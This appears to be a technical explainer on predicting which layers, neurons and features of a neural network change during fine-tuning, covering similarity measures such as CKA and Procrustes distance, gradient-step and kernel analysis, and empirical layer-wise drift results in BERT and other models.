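# Predicting where fine-tuning changes a neural network's internal representations

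## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned something general. For example, a developer might take a language model trained on a large body of text and train it a little more on medical questions or examples of polite refusals. This changes the network's weights (the numbers it stores) and therefore its activations (the numbers each part of it computes for a given input). Some layers, neurons and internal features barely change, while others change a lot. The question is whether measurements of the network just before fine-tuning (the starting model) can predict where the network after fine-tuning (the tuned model) will differ.

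A usable forecast would let an auditor decide, before fine-tuning begins, which parts of a model to check for unwanted side effects. It would also let a developer train only the parts that need to change, which saves computation and may protect abilities the model already has.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use because studying it takes little computing power, has 12 layers, and a typical model with seven billion weights has 32.

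Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP neurons. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore a running sum of the attention and MLP outputs so far, called the residual stream (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026). A representation is the pattern of activations at one place in the network across many inputs. It can be written as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

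Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with correct answers and adjusts the weights to make each answer token more likely, given the prompt and the answer so far. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, is often about 8 and limits how complicated the correction can be. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own answers, a rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely.

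### Four grains of location

"Where" can mean a layer, a component, a neuron or a feature. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so a prediction about neurons is far more specific than one about layers, and far easier to get wrong.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network may represent one concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds such directions, called features. It takes an activation vector x and computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of the learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of feature activity, so that only a few of the thousands of features are active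 on any input. Researchers then label each feature by reading the inputs that activate it most. Crosscoders extend the method to two models at once.

Papers differ in what they call a "neuron" or a "component", so two results "at the neuron level" may be about different kinds of object. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single entry in a weight matrix, so its top 20% of neurons in the model Mistral-7B comes to 1.4 billion weights. It uses "component" for a whole weight matrix, while *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attention head or an MLP.

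### Three meanings of change

The simplest thing to measure is the change in the weights. If W is a weight matrix in the starting model and ΔW is the difference after fine-tuning, the relative size of the change is ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Computing this doesn't require running the model on any inputs.

Activations depend on inputs, so a researcher runs the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models and compares the activations at each place in the network. For attention heads, Li and colleagues compare how each head distributes its attention over earlier tokens before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For whole layers, most studies use the similarity scores described below.

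Causal importance is how much the output changes when a researcher replaces a component's activation. The usual method, activation patching, needs a clean input and a corrupted one. Li and colleagues take a film review such as "a sometimes tedious film" and mask the word "tedious". The researcher runs both versions, copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and records the effect on the answer. That requires a separate pass through the network for every component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, so most large studies use a quick approximation called attribution patching:

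importance of a ≈ (a on the clean input − a on the corrupted input) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation and m is some measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one. The derivative ∂m/∂a measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. A neuron scores highly only if both factors are large. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, its activation must differ between the two inputs, and that difference must affect the prediction.

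Scores of this kind are also used to identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. To track a circuit through fine-tuning, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines circuit distance as the sum of the absolute changes in every connection's importance.

The answer to "Where did the model change?" depends on whether change is measured in weights, activations, or causal importance. Suppose a developer trains only layer 5 of a 12-layer model. Only the weights in layer 5 change, but the activations change in layer 5 and probably in every later layer, because those layers receive different inputs. A neuron in layer 3 keeps its old weights and activations, but its causal importance may still rise or fall because layer 5 now uses its output differently.

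Papers do not always separate how much a layer changes from how much the tuned model depends on that change. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, describe certain layers as most affected by fine-tuning, but they measure the test loss (the model's error on held-out examples) after putting the starting model's weights back into a group of the tuned model's layers. This shows how much the tuned model depends on the changes in those layers. A layer could change a great deal and still score low on this test if the change did not help with the task.

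### Measuring change in activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the activations at one place in the network to test whether they carry certain information, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Comparing probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning measures change only in the information the probe was trained to detect. A successful probe also does not show whether the network itself uses that information. Li and colleagues use "probing" for a different procedure that requires no trained classifier. They feed each layer's activations directly into the model's own output stage to see what it would answer.

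Two other measures compare whole representations. Let X be the table of activations from the starting model and Y the table from the tuned model, with rows for inputs and columns for neurons, and with each column's average subtracted. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its common linear form is

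CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is the cosine between two tables, one for each model. Each table contains the dot products between the model's activations for every pair of inputs, which measure how alike those activations are. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a measure of change.

Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between X and Y after the best possible rotation (or reflection) of one onto the other. In squared form it is

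d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·s(XᵀY)

where s(·), the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually divide X and Y by their norms first, because otherwise, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, the result also depends on their overall scale. After that step the distance runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41.

Both measures ignore rotation. An example with a two-neuron layer, four inputs, and two hypothetical outcomes of fine-tuning shows how much this affects the results.

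| Input | Starting model | Tuned model, rotated | Tuned model, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the rotated model, every vector has made a quarter turn, so the cosine between each input's old and new vectors is 0. For input 1, for example, the dot product is 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. By this measure, nothing of the old representation is left, but CKA and Procrustes distance both show no change. For CKA, XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 8, and YᵀX has −2 and 8 off its diagonal. The numerator is 4 + 64 = 68 and the denominator is √68 × √68 = 68, so CKA is exactly 1. The Procrustes distance is exactly 0.

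Which answer is right depends on the rest of the network. Kornblith and colleagues observe that if the next layer's weights undergo the opposite transformation, the output stays the same, and in that case CKA's answer is the sensible one. But if the next layer is unchanged and uses the first neuron to tell input 1 from input 2, it now receives 0 for both inputs instead of 2 and −2, so it can no longer use that neuron to tell them apart. Ignoring rotation makes sense for two networks trained from separate random starts, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. It is harder to defend for fine-tuning, because the tuned model inherits its neurons from the starting model, so fine-tuning caused any rotation.

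The flattened model has the opposite problem. Inputs 3 and 4 have become identical, so no later layer can distinguish them, yet CKA is still 0.97 because it weights each direction by its variance, and the lost direction had little. The normalised Procrustes distance is 0.46, about a third of its maximum.

The same thing happens in full-size models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions of greatest variation), starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random seeds. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA crossed this threshold, and by then a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives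 50%. Procrustes distance was better but still not very sensitive, crossing its threshold at about 85%, with the probe at 70%. A fine-tune that adds one small but important feature could easily leave both measures almost unchanged.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a ranking of places by expected change, which the forecaster fixes before the full fine-tuning begins. For layers, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a layer's predicted and actual rank, and there are n layers, then

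ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking gives ρ = 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and an uninformative one gives about 0. When 32 layers are ranked at random, ρ typically differs from 0 by about 0.18.

When there are thousands of neurons or components, the order of the lower-ranked ones hardly matters, so researchers count the overlap between the top of the predicted list and the top of the real one. If each list has k entries drawn from N candidates, chance gives an overlap of about k²/N. Chen and colleagues report in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that about 30 of their 50 top components also appeared in the top 50 of the fully tuned model. The ranking has more than 2,000 components, so chance would give an overlap of about one. Some papers use the Jaccard overlap instead, which is the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. For two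 lists of 50 that share 30 entries, the Jaccard overlap is 30/70, or 0.43, while the shared fraction of each list is 0.6.

The figure of 30 also comes partly from fitting to the fully tuned model. The method has a setting for how far to extrapolate, and Chen and colleagues found the best range for each task by checking the overlap with that model.

Some kinds of component are more common than others, so a list can beat a uniform random draw merely by containing the right mixture of heads and MLPs. Li and colleagues therefore divide each type's share of the top connections by its share of the whole model. They also compare their top connections directly with random ones. Corrupting the 400 connections they had ranked highest reduced task performance by 79% to 86%, but corrupting 400 random connections also reduced it by 44% to 67%, so the first result alone overstates how much the ranking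 matters.

An indirect way to score a forecast is to train only the places it picks and compare how well the model learns with the result of training randomly chosen places on the same training budget. *Beyond Static Interpretability* compared random placement of LoRA ranks with static localisation, which picks places by their importance in the starting model. Random placement scored slightly higher on a set of language-understanding tasks (96.9% to 96.3%), but static localisation scored higher on arithmetic (83.5% to 76.4%). This test cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones on easy tasks. Even a score well above random only shows that the chosen places are good ones to train, and unrestricted fine-tuning might have changed others.

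For layers, the rule that later layers change more is a much tougher baseline than chance. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that activation change rose towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Anyone can rank layers by number without inspecting the model. A forecast of activation change that scores 0.8 is no better than this baseline if layer number also scores 0.8, so the more useful measure is how much the forecast adds once depth is known.

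A related difficulty is that change usually varies gradually from one layer to the next, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent tests. Two curves that both rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1, whatever makes each of them rise. Curves that rise and fall can also match by chance. Suppose two unrelated curves each make one full wave over 32 layers, starting at random points. If they are three layers apart, ρ is still about 0.82. It will be above 0.8 for one pair in five and below −0.8 for another one in five. If the 32 values were in random order, a correlation that strong would occur less than once in a million tries. A standard significance test assumes random order, so an accidental match between two waves can produce an extremely small p-value.

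Averaging makes this worse, because Liu and colleagues compute both their forecast and their outcome over groups of 2k + 1 neighbouring layers, and the groups for two adjacent layers share all but one layer. Adding datasets does not help much, because in their results the ranking of a model's layers stays much the same from dataset to dataset. Adding models would help, and so would a better test of chance. Such a test would shift the forecast curve along the outcome curve by a random number of layers, many times, and count how often the match is as good as the real one.

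A prediction also can't be expected to match the outcome of fine-tuning better than a repeat of the same fine-tuning and measurement would. Two runs with different random seeds will not change exactly the same places, and the measurement adds its own noise. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues estimate part of the measurement noise by extracting a circuit twice, from two random fifths of the data, and correlating the results.

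### What a forecast may look at

Forecasts use different amounts of information, so a fair comparison of their scores has to state what each one used. The most demanding kind uses only the starting model. Liu and colleagues use any convenient text to find layers where the representation differs sharply from that of neighbouring layers, and predict that fine-tuning will matter most there, whatever the training data. If this works, where fine-tuning matters most is a property of the starting model, and one measurement is enough for every later fine-tune.

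Other forecasts also use the training data or the training objective, without updating any weights. Billa runs inputs through the starting model and compares the last-layer gradients of the old and new objectives to estimate how steeply change will rise with depth. Static localisation also belongs in this group because it needs examples of the task to find the circuit. According to *Navigating by Old Maps*, its weakness is that the tuned model may come to rely on components that hardly mattered in the starting model, and a developer who trusted the old circuit would have frozen those components.

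The most permissive kind of prediction allows a trial run, a very short fine-tuning whose early changes to the representations are used to predict the rest. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, the trial run makes one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This takes little compute, but it requires the actual fine-tuning data and some training. A forecast built on a trial run should at least be more accurate than using the trial run's changes directly as the prediction.

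## What the mathematics of a gradient step allows one to predict

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps, each of which moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. A few lines of algebra give the change that one step makes to one layer's output. The formula has two factors, and only one of them comes from the starting model's activations.

### One step at one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W. Both matrices of an MLP and the matrices inside attention are linear layers. Let h(x) be the activation vector that enters the layer when the network processes input x. The layer's output is y(x) = W h(x).

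Suppose the network now takes one training step on another input, x′. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, works backwards from the loss and finds an error signal δ(x′) at each layer. The error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It has one number per output neuron, and a positive number means that raising that neuron's output would raise the loss. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that a neuron's error signal is found by weighting each error signal in the next layer by the strength of the connection, adding up the results, and multiplying the sum by the neuron's own sensitivity at its current activation.

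The gradient for a single weight is the error signal at its output end times the activation at its input end. Gradient descent moves every weight against its gradient, so the whole matrix changes by

ΔW = −η δ(x′) h(x′)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. If x now passes through the altered layer, the output differs from before by ΔW h(x), which is

Δy(x) = −η δ(x′) [h(x′) · h(x)]

The bracket contains the dot product of the two inputs' activations, a number that measures their overlap. It is large when both inputs produce strong, similar activations, and zero when these are orthogonal (at right angles). A step on x′ therefore pushes the output for x in the direction −δ(x′), and the overlap determines how far.

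This is exact as long as the vector entering the layer stays the same. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the idea to work from the 1960s and extends it to a whole training run. The trained layer's output equals the output of its initial weights plus one term for every training input. Each term is an error signal times the overlap between that training input's activations and the current input's. An input whose activations are orthogonal to those of all the training inputs therefore gets the same output as before training. The terms depend on the activations and errors at each step, so nobody can compute them before training.

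A layer's output can also change because its input has changed. If updates to earlier layers have moved h(x) by Δh(x), the output moves by a further W Δh(x), to first order. The formula for Δy(x) leaves out this term.

### Why activations alone are not enough

Take two layers, A and B, and a learning rate of 0.1. In layer A the two inputs' activations have an overlap of 4, but the error signal has a size of only 0.05. In layer B the overlap is 1 and the error signal is 0.5. The outputs change by

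- layer A: 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02
- layer B: 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

Layer B changes two and a half times as much as layer A, although a forecaster who measured only activations would expect layer A to change four times as much as layer B.

The starting model contains some information about the error signal. By the chain rule, the error signal at a layer is the error at the network's output times the output's sensitivity to that layer, which is a property of the starting model. In a network with one output and one training example, a different correct answer would scale the error signals in all layers by the same factor without changing their ranking. But a language model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary, so the correct answer affects which outputs' sensitivities count. A batch also combines the contributions of many examples, which may reinforce or cancel each other.

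Someone with the training data can compute all this before the first step. Anyone who has only activations on unrelated text must instead assume that the error signals follow much the same pattern across layers whatever the task. That assumption is compatible with the algebra, but nothing in the algebra supports it.

Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) studies a case where the developer can adjust the error directly. The developer attaches a new output layer to a pretrained network, trains that layer alone for a while and then trains the whole network. A longer first stage usually leaves smaller prediction errors, so full training begins with smaller updates to the features beneath the output layer. Ren analyses the later change in the features by its "energy" and direction, and gives toy examples in which the features adapt strongly, mildly or hardly at all. Two developers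 who trained the output layer for different lengths of time could therefore begin full training with the same internal activations and the same data, yet change the representations by very different amounts.

### The linearised account of a whole network

The same reasoning extends to the whole network if its output is nearly a straight-line function of its weights over the distance that fine-tuning moves them. Let θ be the list of all weights, θ₀ their starting values and f(x; θ) one output of the network. The linear approximation is

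f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. One gradient step on x′ then changes the output for x by about

Δf(x) ≈ −η χ K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Here χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and K is the neural tangent kernel. If K stays the same throughout fine-tuning, the starting model and the training data determine how the outputs will change.

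K is a sum over all weights, so it splits into one part for each layer. For a linear layer that acts once on each input, the part is [h(x) · h(x′)] × [g(x) · g(x′)], where g is the sensitivity of the network's output to the layer's output. These parts show how much each layer's weight change contributes to the change in the final answer, which is different from how much the layer's own activations change. For the latter, one can put an internal activation a in place of the output on the left:

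Δa(x) ≈ −η χ [∇a(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)]

In a first-order forecast of where activations will change, only changes to the weights before an activation matter, because later weights have no effect on it. The forecast includes change inherited from earlier layers. It requires the training data but can be made without fine-tuning the network. Ren's framework also treats hidden representations as among the things a training step acts on.

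*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a form of the result for the first token of an answer, in which the change in the log-probabilities is −η·A·K·G plus a remainder of order η². G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, K is the kernel, and A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Ren and Sutherland use their analysis to suggest why fine-tuning strengthens certain hallucinations, such as answering one question with facts from the training answer to another. However, their predictions concern outputs and do not rank layers or neurons.

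### When the linearised account holds

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, phrasing each task as a blank to fill in. For instance, they added "It was ___" to a film review and compared the scores for "great" and "terrible". They then tried to solve the same tasks using only the kernel of the model before fine-tuning.

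The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On a sentiment task with 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3%, against 89.0% for fine-tuning with ordinary gradient descent. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it scored 56.0%, against 80.3% for fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues checked two further conditions, because a good score does not show that fine-tuning itself behaves linearly. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and the kernel's entries had to change by an average relative distance of less than 2. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand, and the second is generous, since it lets a typical entry change by more than its original size. The first check also used the weights from the finished fine-tuning, so it shows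 that the linear approximation can describe the result afterwards, which is easier than predicting it.

They argue that the account works when the starting model can already nearly do the task. They prove that if a sufficiently wide pretrained network has almost no output error on the prompted task, fine-tuning will behave linearly. The failures fit this reasonably well. The TREC prompt added only a colon to the blank, and two other failing tasks had prompts that produced ungrammatical sentences.

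The linearised account is most reliable when representations change least. In the infinitely wide limit, where it becomes exact, the internal representations are essentially frozen, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out, and real networks often operate far from that limit. When the changes are small, the formula for Δa(x) can still rank layers by how much they change, but the ranking may fail when fine-tuning reorganises the representations. How much a network reorganises depends partly on the size of the initial weights, both overall and in each layer relative to the others, according to research reviewed in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026).

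The training method also matters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a rule checks the answers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about three billion weights, reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel on 256 samples, while supervised fine-tuning changed it more. The main directions of the features also rotated less under reinforcement learning. A linear forecast should therefore be more likely to work for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. The changes may be smaller because the model trains on answers it generated itself, which already have fairly high probability under the model.

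### Long training, Adam and LoRA

Errors shrink at different speeds, so the ranking after one step may not last. Suppose layer B's error comes mostly from examples that the network learns quickly, and halves at every step, while layer A's error stays the same. If the overlaps remain fixed and each layer keeps moving in the same direction, layer B's total change approaches 0.1, while layer A's grows by 0.02 per step and overtakes it at the fifth step. The ranking reverses here even though the kernel is fixed, and in a real network the overlaps and sensitivities also drift.

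Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, calculate how far the weights can travel, assuming a squared-error loss. They add a penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. After training for time t, the distance travelled is at most

C (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where C depends on the starting error and on how steeply the outputs respond to the weights. Without the penalty the bound is simply C·t. With λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the penalty lowers it from 100C to about 10C. Even then, their bound on the gap between the real outputs and the linearised ones keeps growing with time. These are upper limits, so the actual gap may be much smaller. Their experiments use the kernel to anticipate how well LoRA will perform, which again is different from where it will change the model.

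A forecast of rankings could remain accurate even if the kernel drifts somewhat. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one training input on other inputs stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. This is encouraging, but the finding ranks inputs, and a similar result for layers would be more useful here.

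Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. For early training with a small learning rate, Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam by a rule that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. This rule can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose each layer has a single output, and both inputs produce the activations (2, 0) in layer A and (1, 0) in layer B. The overlaps are 4 and 1, as before. Because the sign rule ignores the size of the error, the outputs change by 2η and η, so layer A now changes twice as much as layer B.

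With many examples in a batch, the errors matter again because they help decide the sign of each weight's total gradient. Still, a forecast that assumes plain gradient descent may be wrong about an Adam run, even when the starting model and data are the same. Comparing accuracies would not reveal this, since Malladi and colleagues found that models trained with the two optimisers scored within four percentage points of each other on their prompted tasks. They derive a separate kernel for the sign rule, but it covers only the early stage of training, and they cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

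LoRA adds a further source of randomness. One of its two thin matrices starts at zero and the other at random values, and only the zero matrix moves on the first step, because each matrix's gradient contains the other as a factor. In the usual arrangement, the random matrix P reads the layer's input, and the first gradient step gives

Δy(x) = −η δ(x′) [P h(x′) · P h(x)]

The overlap now comes from randomly compressed activations. Malladi and colleagues prove that this leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the rank is large enough. At a rank of 8, however, the error in a single overlap can be considerable. Two orthogonal unit vectors have an overlap of 0, but after compression it is typically about 0.35 above or below that. Each layer draws its own random matrix, so which layers move first depends partly on chance. After the first step both matrices change, and the correction, which is their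 product, is no longer linear in the weights being trained.

### Predicting how well fine-tuning will work

A paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning asks how much anyone can know about a fine-tuning run in advance. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) treat the tuned model's final score R as a random quantity, because runs with different random seeds end differently. A forecaster who has spent an amount of compute c on a trial run has information I_c. The best possible forecast then has an expected squared error of

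L(c) = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)]

where I_∞ is the information from the complete run. The first term is a fixed limit that no trial run can lower. The second is the uncertainty that comes from having seen only part of the run, and it shrinks as the trial gets longer.

The uncertainty cannot shrink arbitrarily fast. Luo and colleagues show that for large c the second term is at least about K·c^(−α), where K and α are positive constants (this K is not the kernel). In their derivation, α depends on how quickly the learning rate decays. If α is 0.5 and the uncertainty falls as fast as the bound allows, halving it takes four times as much compute. The proof assumes that training has reached a smooth region where the gradients remain randomly noisy, so it does not cover abrupt changes early in a run.

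Luo and colleagues then sort tasks into three regimes:

- **Static-sufficient:** facts about the model and data nearly settle the outcome, and a trial run adds little. Their example is sentiment classification.
- **Dynamic-critical:** the outcome is predictable in principle, but only after a fairly long trial. Grade-school arithmetic problems belong here.
- **Noise-dominant:** the forecast stays poor however long the trial is, for example because the labels are unreliable.

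The experiments used five language models and five tasks, with 1,500 runs for each task and trial length. After 25 training steps, 69% of the tasks fell into the same regime as in the full analysis. This rose to 90% after 100 steps and was unchanged after 200, which took 71% more compute than 100.

These percentages show only that the classification settles early, not that it forecasts anything else, because Luo and colleagues assigned the regimes after the fact from fitted uncertainty curves. They also forced the curves never to rise before fitting them. The complete run includes the final weights, so under the theory the fixed limit should contain only randomness in the evaluation, yet they also attribute it to noisy labels and a poor match between model and data.

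The framework concerns performance, not the location of changes. R is a single score, and two runs can reach the same score by changing different layers. The split into two terms would also hold if R were the share of representational change in layer 20, but Luo and colleagues did not measure anything like this. A trial of 100 steps may be enough to classify a task, but ranking its neurons could take more steps or far fewer.

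## Activations compared before and after fine-tuning, layer by layer

We can't tell from the algebra of a gradient step which layers will change most in a real network, so researchers have measured the changes. In most language models the change is small near the input and grows towards the output. The exceptions are more interesting to a forecaster, because a simple ranking by layer number mispredicts them.

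### The pattern in BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it picks out the answer to a question from a passage of text. In dependency parsing, it identifies which other word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on.

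The researchers took 5,000 tokens and, for each model separately, computed the cosine between the activations of every pair of tokens. The similarity score for a layer is the correlation between the starting model's cosines and the tuned model's. Like CKA, this score doesn't change when the activations are rotated.

The lower layers barely changed on any task, but the depth at which change began varied. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original model. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model had begun to diverge by layers 4 and 5. All three tasks started from the same kind of model, so measuring BERT alone could not have predicted these differences.

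*SliceFine* (2025) reports that drift also depends on the task when the trained corrections are small (rank 1 to 7). On two paraphrase-detection tasks, CKA stayed high even in the final layer, but on sentiment and grammaticality tasks, the upper layers drifted further as the rank increased.

The amount of change also depends on the texts used to measure it. Merchant and colleagues found much more change on examples resembling the fine-tuning data than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, although the change increased towards the output for both. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the examples' original arrangement.

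Merchant and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the last layers may receive the largest updates because gradients can shrink as backpropagation carries them from the loss towards the input. If this were the whole explanation, the depth profile would reflect the training procedure more than anything particular to the model's representations.

### The same measurement in 15 models

Billa tested it in 2026, after measuring the pattern on a much larger scale, in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, but the set included Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Both carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention to access earlier tokens.

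The training objectives also varied. Some were close to what the models had learned in pretraining, such as predicting the next token (causal language modelling) or filling in hidden words. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive objectives, train a model to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same sentence.

For each run, Billa fed 290 short mathematical and relational texts through the model before and after training. At seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the final layer, Billa averaged each text's activations over its tokens and computed the Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA. The last step was to fit a straight line to the seven distances:

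Δ(d) = αd + β

Here d is the depth as a fraction of the network and α is the slope. A positive α means change tends to increase towards the output. For example, when BERT-base received more training on filling in hidden words, the Procrustes distance was 0.07 at the shallowest depth and 0.33 at the deepest, and α was 0.265.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. The exception was a run of CodeGen, a model for writing computer code, with a slope of about −0.03. For models with more than one billion weights, the slope was also positive in all 12 combinations of model and objective, although Billa used only LoRA on the models with more than two billion.

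The count of 189 is weaker evidence than it seems. The 190 runs consist of 38 pairs of model and objective, each trained in five ways. One of the five froze the bottom half of the layers, which made a positive slope almost certain in those 38 runs. Billa's standard training procedure also gave each layer a learning rate 5% lower than the layer above it, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model had little more than half the learning rate of the top one. The difference in rates doesn't matter much in BERT-base, where the same task gives a slope of 0.257 with equal learning rates.

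A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changes most. In one ordinary run of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on SimCSE, the distances were

| Depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.13 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.57 |

The slope is 0.418 because the first point is so low. But the change peaks at a depth of 0.40, and the final layer changes less than every other layer except the shallowest. Ranking these seven places by depth would give a rank correlation of only about 0.13 with the measured change. The peak came before the final layer in 8 of Pythia's 20 ordinary runs. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasting, because it leaves something to predict beyond what layer number explains.

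### Giving every layer the same size of step

To test whether larger updates in the later layers cause the slope, Billa trained five of the transformers with a modified procedure called equal-step. At each training step:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Let the optimiser, a variant of Adam, make its normal update.
3. For each layer, divide the size of the update by the size of the saved weights.
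4. Stretch or shrink the update so that this ratio is exactly 0.001, without altering its direction.

Suppose layers 2 and 12 both have weights of size 50. The optimiser moves layer 2 by 0.01 and layer 12 by 0.2. Equal-step multiplies layer 2's update by 5 and divides layer 12's by 4, so both layers move by 0.05.

If larger updates to late layers were the only cause, the slopes should disappear under equal-step training. Billa compared models with two designs. In a sequential block, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In a parallel block, the MLP and attention read the same vector, and the block then adds both outputs. The table gives the slope under standard training, then under equal-step training.

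| Model | Block | Language modelling | Filling in spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
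| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

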